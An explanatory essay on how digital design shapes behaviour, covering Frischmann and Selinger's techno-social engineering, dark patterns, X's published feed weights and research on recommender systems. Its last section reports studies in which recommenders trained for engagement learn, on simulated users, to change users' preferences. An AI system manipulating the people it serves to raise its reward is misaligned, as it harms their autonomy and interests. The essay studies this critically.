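# Techno-social engineering: how digital environments shape human behaviour, and whether that design is a form of control

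## What is techno-social engineering?

Techno-social engineering refers to the ways technologies, combined with social forces such as law, custom and institutional authority, shape what people think, perceive and do. *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), by Brett Frischmann, a law professor who works on information technology, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher of technology, gives the fullest account of the idea. They apply the term to factories, schools and television as well as to smartphones and websites, but their main worry is whether people's beliefs and choices remain their own, given the design of the digital environments in which they now spend much of the day.

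### The journal and the Fitbit

Their first example is a physical education class. Oral Roberts University, an evangelical university in Tulsa, Oklahoma, has had a fitness programme since it opened in 1965, and students used to record their exercise by hand. In the autumn of 2015 the university began moving incoming students to the Fitbit, a wrist-worn tracker that counts steps and measures heart rate. In its announcement, Oral Roberts University (2016) explained that the trackers feed into the electronic gradebook, which logs the points automatically. Students had to reach 150 minutes of raised heart rate a week, and tracked activity counted for up to a fifth of the physical education grade.

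Accounts differ on how compulsory the scheme was. The university's announcement calls the Fitbit an option, but Addady (2016), in *This University Is Making its Students Wear Fitbits*, reported that all incoming students had to wear one and older students could opt in. Frischmann and Selinger write that students wore the device throughout their college years. The International Business Times, in *Not All Oral Roberts Students Need To Wear Fitbits*, had already disputed the same claim from other outlets.

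The public argument was about privacy, and it soon died down. A representative of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, saw no privacy problem as long as the device did not collect location data. On this view, the Fitbit just made it easier to collect the same information as the journal. That is nearly right, although the model in use also recorded how well its wearer slept, according to the Daily Herald. The university needed only steps and minutes of exercise for the grade.

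Frischmann and Selinger object that the comparison leaves out what the student does. They borrow the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance", which means an action that an object or environment makes possible for its user. A chair affords sitting, and a handwritten page affords crossing out and second thoughts. Under the old system, students had to remember to check their heart rates and convert each session into points. A ten-minute mile earned about three and a half points, and the weekly target was between 30 and 50. A student writing for an instructor also had to decide how to present herself. If she had jogged for 21 minutes, she could write 21, round down to 20 or claim 30. Frischmann and Selinger see even this temptation as an advantage of the journal, because it makes her exercise judgement about honesty and about how others will see her.

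The Fitbit wearer makes no such decision. She puts the device on and the total appears in the gradebook. Instead, she practises handing over data about her body to the university and to a company whose interests may differ from hers. She will probably also leave the settings as she finds them. People tend to stay with defaults, the options that take effect when they do nothing, especially when an authority such as a university has chosen them.

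The two tools plainly give students different things to practise, but Frischmann and Selinger offer no observations of the students themselves to show whether the practice has a lasting effect. Their nearest evidence comes from research on note-taking, in which students who write by hand appear to understand concepts better than students who type. They acknowledge that one of their central suggestions, that Fitbit wearers will accept surveillance more readily elsewhere, needs empirical testing. The old paper log was also less like a diary than their description implies, since much of the work was arithmetic. A professor in the department that ran the programme told the Daily Herald that the paper method "was not very accurate". Frischmann and Selinger propose that students keep wearing the tracker and also write about the data in a journal.

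### The definition and its parts

In their book, Frischmann and Selinger define techno-social engineering as processes in which "technologies and social forces align and impact how we think, perceive, and act". The technologies include devices and software, as well as older tools such as the clock and the assembly line. The social forces include rules, institutions, expectations and other people. At Oral Roberts, the social forces were the fitness requirement, the grade and the university's standing among its students. They are interested in the effect that technology and social forces have together, as when a Fitbit and a grading rule push students towards the same behaviour.

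Frischmann (2016), in *Thoughts on Techno-Social Engineering of Humans and the Freedom to Be Off*, counts legal and social institutions among the tools of techno-social engineering, and he regards every technology as social and every institution as partly technological. His best example is the "I agree" button. Website designers built the button and the link to pages of terms beside it. But the button binds the user only because contract law accepts a click as consent, and courts could have decided otherwise. Users cannot negotiate the terms and in most cases cannot understand them, so reading them is a waste of time and people click without doing so. Neither the software nor the legal rule would have produced that habit alone. Frischmann suspects that legal scholars overlook such cases partly because they think of law as an acceptable way to shape conduct and do not call it engineering.

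Frischmann and Selinger concede that "construct", "influence", "shape" or "manipulate" would have come close to what they mean. They chose "engineer" because engineers design and use tools to reach a chosen end, and because the word suggests a comparison between designing an environment and designing the people who live in it.

Frischmann avoids the word "manipulate" partly because it usually implies something covert, with an ulterior motive. An environment can shape people's beliefs and preferences openly, and repeated contact with it may still make them more programmable. He adds that a charge of manipulation tends to turn the discussion towards procedural questions, such as whether people gave informed consent or could opt out. Those questions matter, but satisfactory answers to them do not settle whether the resulting habits are good for people or who gains power from them. He accepts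 that distinguishing influence from manipulation is useful in some settings, such as consumer protection law.

"Engineering" implies a purpose, but Frischmann and Selinger also apply the term to effects that nobody intended. They say that the click-to-agree mechanism in online contracts was probably not meant as a tool for conditioning people but may have become one through gradual refinement. The definition allows for this, since technologies and social forces can align without anyone having aligned them. The distinction between intended and unintended effects still matters, because blame, and often legal liability, may depend on whether someone designed an environment to shape behaviour. That is harder to show than that the environment shapes behaviour.

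### Engineers, tool users and the people engineered

Frischmann's 2016 article separates three parties: the engineer who designs a tool, the tool user who deploys it, and the person whose thoughts or conduct it shapes. In the Oral Roberts case, Fitbit's designers were the engineers, the university was the tool user, and the students were the people engineered. The same wristband could serve a university that wanted healthy students and a company that wanted customers and data.

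One party can fill more than one of these roles. A social media company that builds and runs its own feed is both engineer and tool user. A runner who buys a tracker to get herself out of bed is a tool user who engineers herself. Frischmann and Selinger discuss at length cases like hers, in which people choose to hand over navigation, memory or self-discipline to a device, and they refuse to treat users simply as victims. In their words, we "let ourselves be trained" by tools we chose in order to train ourselves. The tracker's designers still play a part even though the runner chose it freely, and they may want her to keep opening the app as well as get fitter.

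Frischmann judges a piece of techno-social engineering by its purpose, its consequences and the relationships among these parties, rather than by the mere fact that it took place. He concedes that such engineering is "inevitable and, in the abstract, value-neutral" in any civilisation. Parents, teachers and legislators all do it. A novelist also does it "in a sense", since a novel is a tool for producing emotions in readers, and most people welcome this.

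The concession applies only to techno-social engineering as a category. Later in the same article, Frischmann says that networked sensors and similar technologies are neither inherently good nor bad, "but they are not neutral either", because they embody choices with consequences. The two statements are consistent because every society shapes its members, but each way of shaping them favours some ends over others. Given the concession, showing that a recommendation feed shapes its users is not enough to condemn it. Anyone who wants to call such a design control has to point to something further about it.

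### From the stopwatch to the smartphone

Among the forerunners of techno-social engineering, Frischmann and Selinger discuss Frederick Taylor at most length. Taylor was an American engineer whose "scientific management" spread through industry in the early twentieth century. He thought factories wasted labour because managers knew too little about the work they supervised. He and his followers timed tasks with stopwatches and recorded every step in notebooks. Sometimes they offered a worker far more than the going wage to find out how much he could do. They then broke the work into small operations and prescribed how to perform each one. Taylor declared that "in the future the system must be first". Henry Ford's assembly line went further and built the system into the factory floor, where the movement of the parts and the shift timetable governed the worker's day. Frischmann and Selinger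 quote Taylor's biographer Robert Kanigel, who wrote that most jobs came to need "less brains, less muscle, less independence".

They take a method from this history. Managers gathered data about behaviour, chose efficiency as the goal and rearranged the surroundings until people behaved as planned. Taylor's critics complained, often correctly, that he filled the gaps in his data with guesswork. Computers, cameras and sensors have since closed many of those gaps, and the method has spread to hospitals, schools and offices. In *Re engineering Humanity*, an interview with the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, Selinger applied the same analysis to web design. He suggested that designers who study eye movements and click rates are doing time-and-motion work on consumers, to get a binding agreement with the least possible effort. He added that this could happen without anyone acting with malice.

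Web design resembles Taylorism in its measuring and adjusting, but the link is more an analogy than a documented influence, and Selinger said only that it "seems likely". Frischmann and Selinger also admit that unplanned Taylorism sounds like a contradiction, since Taylor's managers acted deliberately.

Frischmann had brought these concerns to digital technology in *Human-Focused Turing Tests* (2014). The computer scientist Alan Turing had proposed judging whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Frischmann reversed the test to find settings where humans become hard to tell from machines, and applied the result to the public policy trend of steering citizens towards rational choices. The paper ended with two cases, a school that gave children activity trackers and a Facebook experiment on its users' emotions. In the 2016 article he set the tests aside and asked what sort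 of people we want to be and what sort of society we want to build. He called this a constitutional question, meaning one about a society's basic commitments. The 2018 book, written with Selinger, combined the tests with this question and added the history of Taylorism.

People have always engineered one another, but Frischmann and Selinger point to changes in scale, personalisation and continuity. The internet reaches billions of people, while a factory reached only its workforce. A television station sent the same programme to everyone who tuned in, but a website can show each visitor something different based on what that visitor did before. Factory shifts ended and televisions could be switched off, but people carry their phones wherever they go, which is why Frischmann and Selinger speak of a "freedom to be off".

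They consider the last difference their own contribution to the study of media. They call it architectural extension, meaning how well a medium fits into different settings and connects them. Television suited the living room and the bar but was out of place in the car. The internet fits nearly everywhere and carries data from one setting to another. When a medium becomes part of the surroundings, people stop noticing it as a separate thing that acts on them.

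Phones are plainly personal, portable and nearly always on. It is much harder to establish that these features add up to greater power over people than any earlier technology had. Frischmann acknowledged this in 2016, calling his claim about unprecedented scale and scope "contestable" and admitting that his stories did not prove it. In their book, he and Selinger describe the internet's influence, as distinct from its reach, as "hard to measure or evaluate generically".

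### Nudges, dark patterns and recommender systems

Much of the research on how digital design steers people uses vocabulary from behavioural economics and the software industry. The most general term is choice architecture, the arrangement of options, defaults and prompts within which a person decides. A school cafeteria has a choice architecture even if nobody planned one, because some food has to come first in the line.

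A nudge is a change in choice architecture meant to alter behaviour without forbidding options or changing prices much. Putting fruit within easy reach is a nudge, but taking crisps off the menu isn't, because it removes an option. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea, and Sunstein counts disclosure requirements, simpler forms and default rules as nudges. Frischmann (2021) sums up their principles in *Nudging Humans*, writing that a choice architect should steer people towards what makes them better off by their own standards and leave the final choice to them.

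Frischmann wrote in 2016 that designing choice architectures is engineering, and that nudging is "simply a more palatable way to say techno-social engineering". He is right that both involve arranging an environment to get a certain behaviour, but techno-social engineering is the broader term. A nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense must be easy to opt out of and must serve the person's interests. Techno-social engineering need not meet either condition, so it includes Taylor's factory, which was not a nudge.

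A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel, and a countdown clock on an offer that never expires. Dark patterns often use the same techniques as nudges. A pre-ticked box may enrol an employee in a pension she is glad to have, or it may add insurance to a plane ticket for a traveller who never wanted it. The default works the same way in both cases, so the mechanism alone is not enough to distinguish a nudge from a dark pattern.

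A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user sees, usually from predictions of that user's behaviour. Social media feeds, shopping suggestions and queues of upcoming videos all depend on such systems. Unlike a cafeteria or a tick-box, which looks the same to everyone who uses it, a recommender system in effect builds a separate choice architecture for each person and revises it as new data arrive.

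The company that runs the system decides what the revisions should achieve. Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a system to increase clicks, replies, viewing time or return visits. The comparison with Taylor fits best here, since the company picks a measurable output, records behaviour and alters the surroundings until the output rises. But Taylor's observers had to stand beside the worker with a stopwatch and then persuade a foreman to change the routine. A recommender system records behaviour and alters the surroundings automatically, for each user separately, and the user may never learn what the target is.

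## How do interfaces steer what people do?

Frischmann and Selinger's main example of steering by design is the "I agree" button, which is much simpler than a recommender system and looks the same to every visitor. They use it to explain how a legal rule, a page layout and years of repetition could together train people to respond without thinking.

### The "I agree" button

The process starts with contract law. American courts judge agreement by outward behaviour, so a click can count as accepting the terms, and it leaves a record that the company can produce later. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), however, a federal appeals court concluded that customers could not reasonably have known about licence terms that were mentioned only further down a download page, where visitors had to scroll to see them. Companies responded with more conspicuous notices, but one-click contracts remained in use.

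Users cannot negotiate the terms, which tend to be very long because adding a clause to a web page costs almost nothing. Frischmann cites research by Yannis Bakos and colleagues, who found that only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small portion.

Clicking to accept a licence dates from boxed software, which would not install until the buyer agreed. Designers could have made buyers type out a clause or answer a question about it, but each extra step delays a customer who is trying to reach something else. Raluca Budiu of the Nielsen Norman Group, a design consultancy, uses the term "interaction cost" for the total mental and physical effort a site demands of its users, including reading, scrolling, remembering and clicking. The agreement screen demands little of this effort beyond a click. Frischmann and Selinger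 believe that the screen's most important design objective is to save the customer's time.

Repetition also steers people. People once signed written contracts mostly for serious matters such as loans, insurance and jobs. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that the number a person enters in a lifetime has risen steeply and now includes contracts for purchases as trivial as a lollipop, though they have not tried to count. They quote the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, who thinks that people who have clicked to accept contracts many times without harm will keep clicking until something extraordinary stops them.

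The last step is the most contentious. The same button has spread from websites to phone apps and televisions, and Frischmann and Selinger argue that the habit has spread with it. A smart television may have a microphone and sits in a room that other people use, so its owner has new reasons to stop and think. She opens the privacy policy but goes back when she sees "1/50" at the bottom of the screen. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow deliberation. Frischmann and Selinger argue that fast thinking in this setting amounts to not thinking at all, because the person is following a script. The owner gets quick access to the service, and the company gets an enforceable contract and whatever data and legal rights the terms give it.

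One objection is that hardly anyone read paper contracts either. Frischmann and Selinger answer that people taking out a mortgage skip the fine print but still think about the price. A free website has no price to consider, because its users give up data and legal rights instead of money, without reading the terms. Other people tell Frischmann and Selinger that they decided long ago to click quickly and rely on journalists, consumer groups and courts to catch abuses. The two doubt that most of these people ever made such a decision, because they can't recall when they made it. This is weak evidence, since people rarely remember adopting a sensible habit.

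Knowing whether people click the same way in different circumstances would be more informative. Frischmann admitted in 2016 that his only evidence was anecdotes and informal surveys of students and audiences. Cookie banners, the boxes that request permission to track a visitor, offer a partial test. In an early draft of a field experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) found that people accepted all cookies more than half of the time even when the banner contained no dark patterns. But larger and better-known firms had moderately higher consent rates, which would not happen if people clicked purely by reflex. The researchers saw no sign of fatigue from frequent pop-ups, although participants grew more inclined over time to close the box. People seem to learn a routine for getting past these boxes, but at least some still notice which site they are on.

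### Defaults, feeds, streaks and obstacles

Other common mechanisms, such as defaults, also work on people who are not paying much attention. The party that sets a default usually benefits from it. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) report in *Designing Consent* that many users dismiss cookie banners without choosing, so the default determines whether the site may track them. Their survey also found substantial confusion about what the default was. In an earlier experiment with cookie dialogs, people who saw a default button accepted more uses of their data than a control group. They were also less able to recall what they had chosen and regretted it more once reminded.

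Autoplay applies a default to how people spend their time. A viewer who does nothing when an episode ends gets the next one, whereas on broadcast television she would usually have seen something else. Endless scrolling similarly removes the bottom of the page by loading new posts before the reader runs out of old ones. A stopping point gives people a chance to decide whether to go on, and without one they have to interrupt themselves. The platform gains viewing time, which it can sell to advertisers or use to keep subscribers. The viewer also benefits if she had meant to watch another episode anyway.

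Intermittent rewards explain why people return to a feed that usually disappoints them. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave pigeons and rats food after an unpredictable number of pecks or lever presses. The animals responded at a high, steady rate and continued long after the food stopped. Slot machines pay out on a similar schedule. Someone who refreshes a feed mostly finds nothing of interest but occasionally finds a message from a friend, so she keeps checking, and the platform gains a visit each time. Some of this unpredictability is not designed, since friends write at irregular hours, but a platform adds to it when it chooses which items to show and when.

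Notifications use a sound or a red badge to prompt people to open an app they were not thinking about. The message may be urgent or exist mainly to bring the user back. Facebook's birthday reminders are a bit of both. Frischmann and Selinger observe that many people treat them as to-do items to cross off as fast as possible. Each greeting gives Facebook another visit and another post.

A streak is a count of consecutive days on which someone has used an app, such as one for learning a language. Missing a day resets the count to zero, so a user on day 200 has more to lose by skipping a lesson than a user on day two, even though the lesson may take no longer. The streak may help a learner who wants to study daily and would otherwise give up. It may also lead her to do the easiest exercise available just before midnight to keep the count, which the company still records as a daily visit.

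Likes and follower counts steer people through other people's reactions. Frischmann and Selinger describe Rameet Chawla, the founder of an app company, whose friends took offence when he stopped acknowledging their photographs on Instagram. He wrote a program that liked their pictures automatically. His follower count surged, the likes on his own photographs doubled, and one friend wrote to forgive him. His friends had taken the automatic likes as a sign of attention and responded in kind. Instagram gained activity from both Chawla and his friends, although he had not looked at their pictures.

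Unlike all of these, obstruction works even on people who have made up their minds. A company can place "reject" on a second screen, or make a subscription much harder to cancel than to start. Some people give up or put off the task, and the company keeps their data or money in the meantime. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) counts obstruction among the most common dark patterns, along with defaults and visual tricks that make one option look more attractive.

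### Finding what works without knowing why

Companies can discover such designs without a theory of habit by using A/B testing, in which they show randomly chosen users different versions of a page and keep the one that performs better. Suppose 3.0 per cent of 100,000 visitors join through one sign-up page, while 3.3 per cent of another 100,000 join through a page with a different button. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 0.08 percentage points, so the second button almost certainly works better. With 1,000 visitors in each group, the typical chance gap would be about 0.8 points, so the same 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. Large platforms can therefore detect much smaller effects than small shops can.

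Small gains also compound, so ten successive changes that each raise sign-ups by 2 per cent raise them by about 22 per cent in total. The company doesn't need to know why any of them worked. A new button might raise sign-ups because it is clearer or because it confuses people into joining, and the company can't tell which from the sign-up rate alone. It could find out by also measuring cancellations, complaints or regret, but it may choose not to.

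A company can arrive at a deceptive design this way even if nobody there set out to deceive. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, presume that dark patterns have spread because they proved the most profitable option in companies' own A/B tests. This is hard to check, since companies keep most of their results secret. Frischmann and Selinger had the same difficulty with the "I agree" button. They looked for published studies of how designers had refined it, found few, and relied instead on informal conversations with designers, lawyers and other experts. They heard about in-house studies of mouse clicks and eye movements, but could not establish that these had shaped the button.

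### Experiments on dark patterns

Academics have used the same method in public. Luguri and Strahilevitz pretended to sell people a data protection and identity theft plan. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterwards. One group saw the offer without dark patterns, a second saw it with mild ones and a third saw it with aggressive ones.

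In slides for the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), Strahilevitz reported that 11 per cent of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26 per cent of the mild group and 42 per cent of the aggressive group. If participants who quit partway through are counted as refusals, the last two figures fall to 25 and 37 per cent, which implies that about one in eight people shown the aggressive version quit. A company using such tactics has to weigh the extra sales against the customers it drives away. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* gives the aggressive group's acceptance rate as more than four times the control group's, but in the slides it is slightly under four times.

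*SusBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents that operate computers fall for dark patterns, summarises which tactics worked on the human participants. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction all raised sign-ups substantially, and less educated people were more susceptible. The experiment measured a single decision about an unfamiliar product, so it could not show how many people would have noticed the charge on a later bill and cancelled.

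Such tactics were already common in online shops. *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping*, published in 2022, describes an automated search of more than 11,000 shopping websites in which Mathur and colleagues found almost 2,000 distinct examples. It also reports its own experiment, in which every dark pattern tested made people more impulsive about buying. However, the purchases were hypothetical, and people may spend imaginary money more freely.

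A 2025 study by Farronato and colleagues came closer to ordinary life. They recruited American internet users to install a browser extension that replaced the cookie banners on the sites they visited with one of six designs, chosen at random. The extension also carried out each person's decision wherever it technically could, so the choices had consequences. Moving an option behind an extra click strongly shifted people towards whatever remained on the first screen, even though clicking once more takes little effort. According to the study's 2024 draft, purely visual changes had smaller effects.

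Critics of regulation argue that people who care about their privacy can learn to protect themselves. Marshini Chetty, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler examined that claim in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, which won a Future of Privacy Forum award in 2026. Their experiment used a realistic online environment with distractions. *Designed to Deceive*, from the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, reports that knowing about dark patterns is not enough to beat them. That fits how obstruction works, since a person can recognise an obstacle and still lack the time to get round it.

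### Handing tasks to a device

People also invite steering when they ask a device for help. Frischmann and Selinger use "outsourcing" to mean handing physical, mental, emotional or ethical work to someone else, often through technology. A person who outsources a task puts in less effort, acts less deliberately and deserves less of the blame or credit for the result. She also understands less about how the task gets done, feels less involved in it and may come to depend on the helper.

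Navigation is their main example. In an extreme version, Max Pfeiffer, a researcher at the University of Hanover, attached electrodes to students' legs and steered them through a park with small electric currents. Users of ordinary satellite navigation still do the walking or driving, but they no longer have to plan the route, read landmarks or remember turnings. They also hand over the choice of the best route, which depends on whether they care most about speed, scenery or quiet streets.

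Frischmann and Selinger connect this to a theory of mind that Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook of what he needs to know and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. They argued that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count as thinking outside it. On this view, the notebook is literally part of Otto's mind.

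Frischmann and Selinger accept the theory for the sake of argument, then ask who is doing the thinking. Otto's notebook contains only what he chose to put there, but a navigation company works out the routes, ranks them and can change the ranking whenever it likes. A driver who trusts the app as she trusts her memory is therefore relying on other people's decisions. Clark and Chalmers did suggest that a person should at some point have consciously endorsed the information stored in such a tool, and Frischmann and Selinger concede that navigation systems arguably fail this condition. But drivers follow the directions anyway, which strengthens Frischmann and Selinger's case.

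One author found himself speeding up while driving because the device displayed his speed and expected arrival time. The other noticed that an app sometimes proposed odd detours in the early morning, when the roads were empty and a shorter route was obvious. After talking to taxi drivers, he concluded that the company was probably using him to collect data about other streets, but as a driver he had no way to confirm this guess. A company could just as easily send drivers past a shop that had paid for the traffic.

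Predictive text raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Apple advertised that its QuickType keyboard could suggest more relaxed wording for a message to a spouse than for one to a boss. A writer who accepts the suggestion saves a few keystrokes, but she also leaves part of the judgement about how to address someone she knows to software, and Apple decides how that software generates its suggestions. Like a default, the suggested word is the easiest one to choose, and chatbots can now draft the entire message.

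There is a good case for handing such things over. The columnist David Brooks wrote that his navigation system had freed him from the "drudgery" of remembering directions, and that the relief "felt like nirvana". Clark argues that people have always shared work with their surroundings, through clothes, cooking and writing, without any real loss of control. Socrates worried that writing would weaken memory. Frischmann and Selinger think he was right, but that people are much better off with it. The philosopher Richard Heersmink accepts that navigation systems and calculators can erode the skills they replace, and suggests weighing those losses against the gains.

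A similar argument applies to the "I agree" button. Frischmann acknowledges that some people might call it humanising because it leaves them time for better things than reviewing contracts. The cookie experiment gives this view some support. Using a model based on their data, Farronato and colleagues estimated that people would gain far more from setting their preferences once, in the browser, than from any improvement to cookie banners, mostly because they would not have to decide again on every site.

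How much people gain depends partly on what they do with the attention they save. Pfeiffer hoped his electrodes would free walkers from looking at maps on their phones, but most of his volunteers said they wanted to check their email as they walked. The gain also depends on the tool. A calculator may weaken its owner's arithmetic, but its manufacturer has no stake in the answers and cannot change them later. The owner of a navigation app may have a stake in the route, and can change it long after the driver has stopped learning the roads.

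## How do recommender systems and chatbots learn to steer people?

A recommender system revises each person's feed automatically, so it may arrive at ways of holding attention that its engineers never thought of, possibly including some that work by changing what people want.

### From thousands of posts to one feed

X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, which users see by default when they open the app. With the May version, X (2026) released a step-by-step description of how the feed works.

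When a user opens the feed, the software fetches her recent likes, replies and shares, along with the list of accounts she follows. A store called Thunder then supplies recent posts from those accounts as candidates, and a model called Phoenix searches for promising candidates by everyone else. Phoenix represents the user as a list of numbers and each post as another list. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and anything from accounts she has blocked or muted.

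Next, a second part of Phoenix predicts how she would react to each remaining post. This part is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, and X adapted it from the language model Grok-1. For each post, it produces a separate probability for each of many actions, such as liking, replying, sharing, muting the author or reporting the post. The model learns from records of what users have done that cyclists enjoy posts about cycling, without X's engineers writing a rule that says so.

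The software then combines the predictions into one number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

Actions that X wants more of have positive weights, and actions that suggest annoyance have negative ones. After some adjustments, the software shows the posts with the highest scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code X released in August 2026, traces a typical request from a few thousand candidates to 50 selected posts, of which 35 reach the feed. The extra 15 leave room for later checks to remove spam or violent posts.

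Whatever the user does next is added to her history, which the software uses when she asks for another feed. X also trains the model on such histories, and Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the August release included the training code. The user's behaviour therefore affects what she sees later, and is itself partly a response to what the feed has already shown her. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls steering that updates itself in this way "hypernudge".

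### What the weights do

The August release also contained the working weights, some of which X has since changed. The most recent figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. The December column below uses his figures, and the August column uses Antipov's.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
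| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

A reply had a weight of 5 in August, or 20 for an original post when the author and the reader followed each other.

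The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports and likes it has already received. On average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would hardly affect the score. After the release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them.

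A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these weights. Suppose a user follows a photographer and a columnist, neither of whom follows her back. The photographer posts a landscape and the columnist posts a provocative remark about politics. The model predicts a 10 per cent chance that she will like the landscape, a 0.5 per cent chance that she will reply to it and a 0.05 per cent chance that she will press "not interested". For the remark, the chances are 3 per cent, 3 per cent and 0.2 per cent. Ignoring other actions, the August weights give the landscape a score of about 0.053 (0.05 + 0.025 − 0.022) and the remark about 0.079 (0.015 + 0.15 − 0.086), so the remark appears first.

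With the December weights, and assuming a reply still counts for 5, the landscape scores about 0.068 and the remark about 0.060, so their order reverses. The user and the posts are the same, but X has changed how heavily it counts her approval and her annoyance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written after an earlier release, notes that platforms often adjust their weights and that Twitter had already updated the published file once.

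X also alters the scores after adding them up. In the August version, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps about 44 per cent, so that one busy account cannot fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. The software may also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, to find out how people respond. Antipov points out that X gives up some predicted engagement for variety.

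All this describes the published code, and outsiders cannot directly confirm that X's servers run the same code. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run parts of the published code themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. That lets them study how the ranking works, but they still lack the live data and any settings that X has kept private.

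### Why changing the user can pay

The formula contains no term for changing people's tastes. But rewarding a system for engagement over many sessions can create an incentive to change them, as another invented example shows.

Suppose a video service can recommend item A or item B. Item A keeps a user watching for 10 minutes every session. Item B keeps her watching for only 8 minutes the first time, but she then forms a habit and watches for 14 minutes in every later session. A produces more viewing over one session, but B is ahead by 22 minutes to 20 after two and by 64 to 50 after five. In general, A produces 10*n* minutes of viewing over *n* sessions and B produces 14*n* − 6, so B stays ahead from the second session onwards.

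A system can choose B even if it gives later sessions much less weight than the current one. Suppose it counts each session at a fraction *d* of the one before, and the sessions continue indefinitely. Item A is then worth 10/(1 − *d*) and item B is worth 8 + 14*d*/(1 − *d*), so B is worth more whenever *d* is greater than one third.

Many systems of this kind use reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to collect more of it over time. Such a system can learn to encourage a habit from records showing that users who received B early on watched more later, even though it has no concept of a habit. Its engineers may not have thought about habits either, since they may have asked only for long-term viewing time.

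The calculation is the same whether B is a cookery series that rewards patience or a stream of videos that makes the user angry and unable to stop. In the first case, most people would say she had acquired a taste. Viewing time, like a sign-up rate, does not measure the difference between the two cases.

### Experiments on simulated users

Researchers began to study this incentive in small simulated environments. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) considers a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it learns more about its users, or because its users become easier to predict, for example when the unpredictable ones lose interest and leave. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change in the user population that the system itself causes.

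"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive "hidden" when a system behaves as though the incentive were absent. An ordinary learner that seeks only immediate reward may never exploit the chance to change its users, but a change in the training method can lead it to do so. The paper demonstrated this with meta-learning, an outer process that compares several versions of a system and keeps adjusting towards the ones that perform best. Each version might consider only its immediate reward, but the outer process favoured versions whose earlier actions had left them with more rewarding users. The proposed remedy was to move learners between groups of users during training, so that a learner would not benefit from changes it had made to its own group.

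In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) use "user tampering" to mean that a recommender increases its long-run engagement by changing its users' opinions or preferences. They drew a causal diagram of media recommendation and traced a route from recommendations through users' preferences to later clicks. They then tested Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error, on simulated users. It learned a policy that shifted those users' preferences.

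They also argue that remedies for similar problems elsewhere in AI do not apply to recommender systems. Engineers can sometimes stop a system from interfering with the device that measures its reward, but a recommender has to affect its users to be useful to them.

The next step was to estimate such changes before releasing a system. An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system meant to serve those wants. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of user behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. To judge which changes were acceptable, they needed a standard of comparison. Their measures included how well the recommended items would suit the user as she was at the start, and how well they would suit the person she would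 have become if the recommendations had been random.

They then subtracted a penalty from a system's reward when it moved users too far from these baselines. In simulation, penalised systems stayed significantly closer to the shifts the researchers had defined as safe, whether the systems were short-sighted or planned ahead. The method learns from data how preferences change, so it could in principle work on real users. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe preferences directly. They can check whether their model predicts what people click, but they have to infer the preferences behind the clicks.

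The baselines are debatable too. A woman who comes to love opera through a streaming service may now enjoy things that would have bored her at the start, and few people would want a penalty for that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models a person whose goals change over time, partly because of what the AI system does, and compares eight ways of defining the system's goal. Each definition either allows influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that it rules out influence people might welcome. Judging the system by the opera lover's later preferences rewards it for making her easy to please, but judging it by her original preferences would leave her tastes unchanged.

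These experiments show that common algorithms can learn to meet their objectives by changing users' preferences when this is possible. But all the experiments used simulated users, whose preferences changed according to rules the researchers wrote, so they cannot show how easily real people's preferences change or whether a commercial feed has changed them.

### What real feeds optimise

Many recommenders in use account only for short-term effects, which limits how far the argument applies to them. X's formula covers the user's reactions to the post in front of her but has no term for whether she will visit more often next month. A video service built the same way would compare 10 minutes with 8 and recommend item A.

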